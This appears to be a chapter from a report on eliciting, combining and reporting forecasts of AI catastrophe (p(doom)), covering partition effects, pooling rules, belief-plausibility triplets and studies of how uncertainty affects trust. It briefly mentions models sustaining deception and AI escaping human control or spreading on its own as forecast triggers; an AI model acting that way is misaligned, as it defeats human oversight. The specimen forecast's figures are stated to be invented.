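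The fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million among college graduates makes it hard to trust any single format for rare events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already said that such forecasts require response options that let people distinguish finely between small probabilities, and practice with probabilities below 1%. They suggested exercises in simulated worlds, where forecasters could also learn to tell stable systems from those that can rapidly get out of control.

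Odds meet the first requirement better than percentages do. Comparisons with known risks can make odds more concrete, but the examples should cover the whole scale evenly, because forecasters' answers may shift towards them.

Runs of heads in coin tosses would make a convenient scale. The probability of five heads in a row is 1 in 32, of ten about 1 in 1,000, and of twenty about 1 in a million. A forecaster could say whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than ten heads in a row, then try longer or shorter runs until she can't say which is more likely. Starting different people at different run lengths would show whether the first comparison affects where they stop.

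A quicker method is to ask first for the order of magnitude and then for a more exact figure. But the ranges offered in the first question form another partition. If they run from "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" down to "1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million", the middle range is "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000". If they continue down to 1 in 10 billion, the middle range is a hundred times lower, and people who lean towards the middle will give lower probabilities.

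An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect among the graduates had surprised the staff. The employee also said that there was little research on low-probability forecasts and that the institute had a project under way. The institute doesn't seem to have published a result showing which format produces the most accurate estimates. One possible test would use rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from unusual accidents. If people shown odds gave more accurate estimates than people shown percentages, that would be some reason to prefer odds for extinction too.

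The other difficulty is giving forecasters a reason to try, since nobody can reward them for being right about extinction. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which the organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median. If both teams take the question seriously, each team's best strategy is to work out the most defensible answer and predict that the other will do the same. The rules have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing. But reciprocal scoring would not remove partition dependence. If both teams see the same list of scenarios, each does best by including any bias the list produces in its prediction of the other's answer.

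### Averages, medians and odds

Suppose two forecasters have given these probabilities:

| | Doom | Stagnation | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Forecaster 2 | 2% | 70% | 28% |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of their probabilities of doom is 11%. The median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, is the same as the average for two people but can be very different in larger groups.

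The third common method is the geometric mean of odds. For two forecasters, it is the square root of the product of their odds. The first forecaster's odds of doom are 20:80, or 0.25, and the second's are 2:98, or about 0.0204. The square root of their product is about 0.0714, which corresponds to a probability of 6.7%.

The methods differ in how much influence they give extreme answers. If nine people put doom at 10% and a tenth puts it at one in a billion, as Claire did for extinction in the 2023 project, the median is 10% and the average is 9%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. If the tenth person had said 0%, the geometric mean would be 0%. The average is more sensitive to high answers, so a few people who write "50%" to mean "I have no idea" can raise it a lot.

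### Does the answer survive a change of categories?

Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities gives 11% for doom, 40% for stagnation and 49% for bloom. Merging stagnation and bloom into "no doom" gives that category 89% and leaves doom at 11%. A researcher can merge the categories before or after averaging and get the same result.

The geometric method fails this test. With more than two categories, a researcher takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each category, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. With two categories, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

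| Category | Geometric mean, two categories | Geometric mean, three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| No doom | 0.885 | |
| Stagnation | | 0.265 |
| Bloom | | 0.443 |
| **Total** | **0.949** | **0.771** |
| **Doom after rescaling** | **6.7%** | **8.2%** |

The figure for doom before rescaling is 0.063 in both columns. The total changes because a geometric mean is lower the more the forecasts differ. The forecasters nearly agree about "no doom", at 80% and 98%, so its geometric mean is high. They disagree strongly about stagnation, at 10% and 70%, so giving it its own category lowers the combined figure for the futures without doom. Rescaling then makes up the difference by raising every category, including doom.

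For this reason, dividing "no doom" into separate outcomes raises the geometric pool's probability of doom, unless the forecasters divide it in the same proportions, which leaves the probability unchanged. People usually respond to the same change in the opposite way, giving doom a lower probability when the list of good outcomes is longer. Even if both forecasters here were coherent and unaffected by the list, the pooled probability would still depend on how "no doom" was divided.

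Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give an even odder case. Two people agree that the chance of no rain is 50%, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. Geometric pooling with heavy and light rain as separate categories raises the chance of no rain to about 51.5%.

The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule for pooling forecasts keeps any probability on which everyone agrees, and gives the same result whether outcomes are merged into broader categories before or after pooling. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the rule must be a weighted average with the same weights for every category.

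Part of the reason is that the pooled probabilities must meet two conditions. If the division of the other futures can't matter, the pooled probability of doom must depend only on the probability each person gave to doom. The pooled probabilities must also add up, so that "stagnation or bloom" gets the sum of the probabilities for stagnation and bloom. Weighted averages meet both conditions. Medians and geometric means fail the second, and rescaling them to meet it breaks the first.

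### What geometric pooling does better

McConway's result would settle the choice if merging categories were all that mattered, but people also learn things after they forecast. Suppose a discovery rules out stagnation. Each forecaster removes it and rescales the rest, so the first forecaster's probability of doom becomes 20 ÷ 90, or 22.2%, and the second's becomes 2 ÷ 30, or 6.7%. We can pool these new probabilities or update the original pool.

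| Method | Doom if we pool first | Doom if we update first |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Geometric, three categories | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The geometric pool gives the same answer whether forecasts are combined before or after everyone updates on the same new evidence, a property called external Bayesianity. An average with fixed weights has this property only in special cases, such as when one person gets all the weight. So a rule that gives weight to more than one person, and keeps any probability on which everyone agrees, can't always stay consistent both when scenarios are merged and when forecasters learn new evidence. A government that needs one figure for a court case or a safety rule might reasonably worry that the average depends on whether it was calculated before or after the forecasters updated.

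Elkin and Pettigrew have a good answer, which is to change the weights. The first forecaster had given 90% to the futures without stagnation and the second only 30%, so the discovery is some evidence that the first is the better guide. Reweighting the forecasters in proportion to those probabilities changes their weights from 50% each to 75% and 25%. The average of the updated forecasts is then 0.75 × 22.2% + 0.25 × 6.7%, or 18.3%, the same as when we pool before updating.

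Another argument for geometric pooling is that it can work better than averaging when people have seen different evidence. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*, one person sees a coin land heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and another sees 30 heads in 100 different tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so they should conclude that the coin is probably close to fair. If we average their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin, we get two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and almost nothing in between. The geometric pool has one peak at 50%, but it gives their combined evidence only half the weight it should have, as if someone had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses.

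Another rule multiplies the probabilities and rescales them without taking a root. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for it over both averaging and geometric pooling. It suits a case where two doctors each become 97% confident of a diagnosis after different tests, and should be even more confident once they combine their results. For our two forecasters, it gives a 1.5% probability of doom with three categories and 0.5% with two, both lower than either person's estimate. The rule treats the forecasters as if each had started with equal probabilities for the listed categories and then found independent evidence, so it implicitly uses the ignorance prior again.

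Forecasters of AI risk have mostly read the same papers and watched the same systems improve. They differ more in how they interpret the evidence than in what they have seen, so the examples of the coin and the doctors fit them poorly. A weighted average seems the better default for a survey of p(doom). Anyone who uses a geometric pool should report the categories along with the result.

### When nobody holds the group's opinion

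Averages and medians can both produce a view that no member of the group holds. Suppose three people answer like this:

| | Doom | Stagnation | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Second person | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Third person | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **30%** | **20%** |

The medians sum to only 60% because they don't all come from the same person. The second person gives the middle answer for doom and bloom, and the third gives it for stagnation. Medians can also sum to more than 100%, as they did in the skeptics' forecasts about the next thousand years. Rescaling the medians here to total 100% would raise doom from 10% to 17%, which is no longer the middle answer. It is better to leave each median as it is, and to use averages when the figures have to add up.

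Averaged probabilities still sum to 1, but the average can be far from every individual forecast. If half of a group puts the probability of doom at 1% and the other half at 60%, the average is 30.5%, which everyone in the group would reject. That figure is still a sensible credence for an outsider who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, even though it doesn't describe what the group believes.

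Averaging can also create a link between events that everyone considers unrelated. Suppose one forecaster gives both an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic a 20% chance, another gives both 2%, and both forecasters treat the events as independent. In the averaged forecast, each event has an 11% chance, but the chance of a pandemic rises to about 18% if there is an AI catastrophe. Elkin and Pettigrew regard this as a serious fault, because a group that bets on its averaged probabilities can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The link makes some sense for the outsider, though, because an AI catastrophe would give her more reason to trust the forecaster who gave both events the higher chance.

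### Experts who use different categories

All of these rules assume that everyone has used the same list of categories. Published estimates of AI risk rarely do, and forecasters who draw up their own categories almost never will. Robert Bordley addresses this problem in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* (2009). The paper builds on statistical work on censored categorical data, in which some records give an exact category and others only a group of categories. For example, a hospital may have recorded some deaths as "heart disease" and others only as "natural causes".

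We can apply that idea to forecasts by treating each expert's probabilities as 100 recorded cases. Suppose Ana gives doom 10% and no doom 90%, while Ben gives doom 20%, stagnation 30% and bloom 50%. Together they have 30 cases of doom in 200, or 15%. Ana didn't divide her 90 cases of no doom between stagnation and bloom, so we divide the remaining 85% using Ben's ratio of 3 to 5, which gives about 32% for stagnation and 53% for bloom. Splitting Ana's 90% equally between the two would assign her an opinion she never expressed.

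This works because Ben's list only divides one of Ana's categories. If Ana had grouped bleak stagnation with doom, and Ben had grouped it with comfortable stagnation, their categories would overlap. The researcher would then have to make another assumption, or ask Ana or Ben one more question, before using one person's figures to fill the gaps in the other's.

The calculation also ignores the effect that the length of each expert's list may have had on their answers. In the linear anchoring model with w = 0.85, Ana starts from 1/2 and Ben from 1/3. Her answer of 10% would then come from evidence that supports about 3%, and his answer of 20% from evidence that supports about 18%. Correcting the answers this way before combining them lowers the pooled probability of doom from 15% to about 10%.

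## How should these estimates be reported?

A pooled figure such as 10% will reach readers who have seen neither the questionnaire nor the calculation, so whoever publishes it has to decide what to print beside it. Each addition makes the figure harder to misread but lengthens the report, and journalists will leave out anything that looks optional.

### The question, the other outcomes and the conditions

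The easiest details to add are the event and its deadline. "A 4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" is only a few words longer than "a p(doom) of 4%", and with it readers would know which of the six possible answers the woman in the earlier example was giving. The deadline should be in the same sentence as the number, because readers easily lose track of it, as Shendruk did with Hubinger's.

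Reports should give the exact question and answer options on a separate line. Without them, readers can't tell whether an estimate rose from 5% to 10% between two surveys because people became more worried or because the questionnaire changed.

A full set of probabilities over named outcomes adds the most information. Readers can add up the outcomes they count as doom and see whether the rest is mostly bloom, as it was for Maya, or mostly stagnation, as it was for Oscar. However, they get six or seven figures instead of one, and all of them depend on which outcomes are listed. Readers, like forecasters, may also be influenced by how the list is divided. If a table has three rows for kinds of doom and one for everything good, doom may look more likely than it would in a single row with the same total. Printing a subtotal for doom should help, as should dividing the good outcomes about as finely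 as the bad ones.

Conditional forecasts are the most useful format for a government because they can show how the risk depends on the policy it chooses. Their weakness is that people drop the condition when they repeat the number. The LEAP experts' median of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 applied only if progress to 2030 was rapid, but it could easily be reported as "experts see a 10% risk". Publishing the probability of each scenario beside the risk in that scenario makes this mistake less likely and lets readers work out the overall risk.

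### Scenarios without probabilities

Some official reports describe several possible futures without estimating how likely each one is. The British Government Office for Science did this in 2023 with five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints". The format suits planners who want to check whether a policy would work in every scenario, and it avoids an argument about numbers that nobody can test.

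If a report describes scenarios without giving probabilities, readers who need probabilities will supply their own. A reader who treats five scenarios as equally likely will give each one 20%. If three of the five are grim, that reader will start with a 60% chance of a grim future, although the writers may have included three only because disasters vary more than successes.

In 2001, climate scientists argued about whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published a set of scenarios without saying how likely they were. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers needed to know the probability of dangerous warming and would make up their own if the experts gave none. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied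 that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can assign them probabilities the way physicists do for natural processes.

Schneider's worry turned out to be reasonable. A later set of emissions scenarios also came without probabilities, and many studies treated the highest one as "business as usual", although some energy researchers thought it very unlikely.

Conditional forecasts settle part of this dispute. Grübler and Nakicenovic are right that a government doesn't need a probability for its own choice of policy, but it does need the probability of disaster under each policy and some estimate of what other governments and companies will do.

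### A separate rating of confidence

The IPCC reports its confidence in a scientific finding separately from the finding's likelihood, which is a probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, asked authors to rate their confidence in a finding according to the evidence for it and how far that evidence and the experts agree. Where possible, authors also give a likelihood. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, a Canadian guide to the two scales, lists five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, and defines "likely" as a probability of more than 66%.

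With two ratings, a reader can distinguish a well-tested 10% chance of rain from a 10% chance of extinction that rests mostly on argument.

Combining likelihood and confidence can be confusing, though. "Extinction is very unlikely (low confidence)" could reassure one reader and alarm another. Even IPCC authors have combined the two scales in different ways. The likelihood terms are also too coarse for extinction. The lowest one covers 0% to 1%, so it would describe both the typical superforecaster's 0.38% and Claire's one in a billion. Reports should therefore give the number alongside the words.

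People respond to ratings of evidence quality. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. Some versions rated the quality of the evidence as high or low, and one gave no rating. People who saw no rating reacted much like those who saw "high". People who saw "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective. According to *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, giving a reason for the low rating didn't change its effect.

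If people read forecasts about AI in the same way, they will assume that a p(doom) of 10% has good evidence behind it unless they are told otherwise. Rating the evidence "low" would correct this, but it might also make people less willing to take precautions. In one of the two experiments by Schneider and colleagues, people who saw "low" were less likely to say they would wear eye protection. That risk isn't a reason to leave the rating out if the forecaster wants to inform people rather than persuade them.

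Readers can't tell from "low confidence" how much an estimate might change, so a forecaster can also say how far a particular finding would move it. For example, evidence that AI could spread and survive on its own would raise Yael's risk estimate by a third and barely change Blake's. Readers then know what to watch for, though not which forecaster has better evidence.

### Belief and Plausibility

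In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes adding numbers to the probability rather than the word a confidence rating adds. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He thinks ignorance is the larger problem in AI. For example, a study may find that models keep up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

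His main example is a six-sided die with three faces that nobody has seen. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. He gives three different answers to how strongly we should expect a star on the next roll:

- **Belief** is 1/6, because one face certainly has a star.
- **Probability** is 1/3, if we assume that stars are as common on the unseen faces as on the three we have seen.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because only two faces certainly don't have a star.

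Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, measures our ignorance. If we could see all six faces, the three answers would be the same.

For AI, Lohn suggests that experts give a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is their certainty that there won't be one, and I is their ignorance. The three sum to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

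Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The forecaster who left 20% for futures she couldn't describe has the triplet [0.06, 0.74, 0.20]. Her Belief of 6% and her Plausibility of 26% are the two ends of the range for her p(doom). The formula for probability gives 7.5%, the same as rescaling did.

Lohn uses the triplets to show how much a p(doom) of 25% can hide. The first two triplets in this table both give 25% by his formula. In the third, an expert who says "25%" means only that there is that much evidence for a catastrophe. The last column shows the result if we instead divide the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

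| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance is divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The first expert knows a lot and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely. The second knows almost nothing, but has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. A government would have more reason to want further research after hearing from the second expert.

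Under the same method, forecasts that are far apart can reflect the same Belief in a catastrophe. In the 2023 project, the skeptics started with a median forecast of 0.1% and the concerned group with 25%. Lohn shows that the skeptics' triplet could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have had a Belief of 0.05% and would have disagreed only about how much evidence there was against a catastrophe. He doesn't think this is what happened. The two groups' arguments suggest that the concerned group had a higher C and the skeptics a higher N, but nobody asked either group the questions that would have settled it.

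Triplets also solve a problem that Norton raised about probabilities. Someone completely ignorant about AI can give doom, bloom and stagnation each a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 100%. She can give "bloom or stagnation" the same two figures without contradicting herself, because Beliefs don't have to be additive. Splitting "no doom" into more categories doesn't force her to change her Belief in doom.

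That is true of the mathematics but may not be true of people's answers. A question that asks for C, N and I lists three options, and someone unsure what to write may lean towards a third for each. The ignorance prior also returns when anyone converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the ignorance equally among the outcomes, since doom would get half of the ignorance if there were two outcomes but a third if there were three. Lohn's formula avoids this by ignoring I, but it then gives a probability of 100% when there is even slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it.

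### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert puts catastrophe at 15% and another at 20%. Lohn first asks what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they are certain that those futures contain no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, he multiplies each part of the first triplet by each part of the second:

- They agree on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
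- They agree on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71 so that it sums to 1 again, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

If the experts are ignorant about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict. One expert's certainty combined with the other's ignorance counts towards catastrophe, so their combined Belief is higher than either expert's own.

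An analyst may also decide that the experts are only 30% reliable. She then multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
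| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two statements, "15%" and "20%", produce Beliefs from 3% to 32% and Plausibilities from 4.2% to 100%. Most of this variation comes from the analyst's guesses about what the experts meant. Asking the experts for triplets directly would remove much of it, though the variation from the choice of rule would remain.

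Lohn recommends Dempster's and Yager's rules for experts with independent evidence, and logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. AI forecasters mostly belong to the second group. Logarithmic pooling is geometric pooling applied to triplets, so its results can still depend on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. Lohn also credits it with giving the same result whatever order the experts are added in, but the order does matter if the analyst uses equal weights at each step, because the last expert added then gets half of the total weight.

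### When the evidence conflicts

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. His example used two doctors, but it works just as well with two forecasters. Suppose one gives bloom 99% and doom 1%, the other gives stagnation 99% and doom 1%, and neither sets aside any weight for ignorance. Doom is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict and gives doom 100%, although both forecasters thought it very unlikely.

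Yager's rule handles this case better, giving doom a Belief of 0.01% and assigning the remaining 99.99% to ignorance. But it discards nearly everything the forecasters told us, including their agreement that doom is unlikely.

Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the inputs were unreasonable. If both forecasters are infallible, bloom and stagnation are impossible and only doom is left. Treating each forecaster as 90% reliable lowers the combined Belief in doom from 100% to about 1%. This is a good reply, but the result then depends heavily on a reliability figure, and forecasts of AI extinction have no track record to base one on.

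Lohn quotes a 1990 paper in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl praised Belief and Plausibility as a language for describing evidence. But Pearl also concluded in that paper that beliefs updated by these methods can't serve as a basis for rational decisions.

The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] doesn't tell a government whether to adopt the safety measure that costs $100 billion and halves the risk of a $100 trillion disaster. If the government uses the expert's Belief, the measure is worth $50 billion and it should refuse, but if it uses her Plausibility, the measure is worth almost $50 trillion and it should accept. A government that always used Belief would ignore every new danger until strong evidence arrived, while one that always used Plausibility would have to guard against any disaster that nobody could rule out.

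Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to "more aggressive policy action". But an expert who gives a high figure out of ignorance would probably find bloom highly plausible too, and that would be a reason to build AI quickly. To weigh the two outcomes, the government has to decide how much of the ignorance to assign to each, which requires something very like a probability.

Lohn concedes that different combination rules give varied and sometimes strange results, which he calls an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. They may instead be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what she says. His main aim is clearer communication. He advises policymakers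 to keep asking for the probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. That advice is worth following even for someone who rejects all the combination rules.

### Do ranges and caveats cost trust?

A simpler way to show uncertainty is to give a range. A range such as "1–20%" should be labeled to show whether one forecaster is unsure or different forecasters disagree. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* showed that the answer options still affect estimates given as ranges. Publishers may also avoid ranges because they fear readers will trust them less.

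For ordinary statistics, this fear is mostly unfounded. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes a first experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 among people who saw a single figure, 4.31 among those who saw the figure with a range, and 3.51 among those who saw the figure with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The difference between the first two averages was small enough to be due to chance.

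Across four experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source. In one experiment, a range lowered trust when it replaced the central figure but not when it accompanied it, which is a good reason to print both. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but people didn't notice any uncertainty either. The researchers also edited a live BBC News article so that some readers saw unemployment given as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 readers who answered questions about the article trusted the number about equally with and without the range.

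Forecasts might be different, since people know the future is uncertain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Some read that COVID-19 would kill about 591 people a day in the coming week, and some of those also saw a range from 371 to 1,081. The wide range had no clear effect on trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. In a larger study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a current statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but had no clear effect on trust in its source.

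Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven of the studies had no major design weaknesses, but they showed the same result. But an average can hide opposite reactions. In the earlier research that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

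Leaving out the uncertainty can also reduce trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. In one version, the government confidently said the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, it gave a range of 50–70% and explained why. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. When they then read that the true figure was nearer 40%, trust fell further among those who had heard the confident version. The explanation may have helped as well as the range. Forecasters of AI risk also revise their estimates, and someone who announced "10%" without a range may lose more trust when revising it to 25% than someone who gave one.

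These results may not apply fully to AI. A range around an unemployment figure is a margin of error, while the range in a report on p(doom) usually reflects disagreement among experts. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, note that people often react badly to such disagreement. In one study they describe, people who read conflicting claims about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas reporting disagreement lowered it by 0.12. Both effects are small, and hiding the disagreement would misrepresent what experts think.

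Readers' own views may also affect how they react to uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted in the same way to uncertainty about migration figures. But *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reaction depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Someone who fears AI might therefore react differently to a range around a high estimate than someone who doesn't.

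### The case for one headline number

People can repeat one number in conversation, compare it with last year's and fit it into a headline, none of which is easy with a table of seven outcomes. A triplet is even harder to quote. Defenders of p(doom) add that a catchy number gets people thinking about a danger they would otherwise ignore.

Some evidence suggests that short, confident statements are shared more. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 2 million Twitter posts about research. When a person's wording was one standard deviation more uncertain than usual, other users shared the post about 4% less. In an experiment, 292 participants were also less willing to share a message with phrases such as "might potentially enhance" than a confident version of it. But the study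 measured vague wording, which also lowered trust most in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. It doesn't show that people would share "6% (range 1–8%)" less than "6%".

A stronger reason to keep a headline number is that it allows comparison, provided the question stays the same. If the same panel answers an identical question every year, a rise from 4% to 8% is informative even if both figures are too high. If speakers define the number differently, their figures can't be compared this way, however easy they are to remember.

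The best compromise is to put a single number first, in a sentence that would still be accurate if a journalist quoted nothing else, and to put the rest directly below it. All the figures in this specimen are invented:

- **Forecast:** AI has a 6% chance of causing human extinction by the end of 2100. This is the average of 200 forecasters in December 2026, and the middle half answered between 1% and 8%.
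- **Other outcomes:** People survive but permanently lose control to AI, 7%; AI progress stalls, 20%; ordinary transformation, 42%; bloom, 20%; other, 5%.
- **By scenario:** The risk of extinction is 12% if AI progress to 2030 is rapid (a 25% chance) and 4% if it isn't (75%).
- **Question:** "What is the probability of each of these six outcomes by the end of 2100?" Forecasters answered in percentages that had to sum to 100. A separate group, who saw only "extinction" and "no extinction", gave extinction 8%.
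- **Evidence:** Confidence is low, because the forecasters relied mainly on theory and on tests of much weaker systems.
- **What would change it:** The forecasters expect to raise the 6% to about 10% if an AI system escapes human control for a month, and to lower it slightly if none does by 2030.
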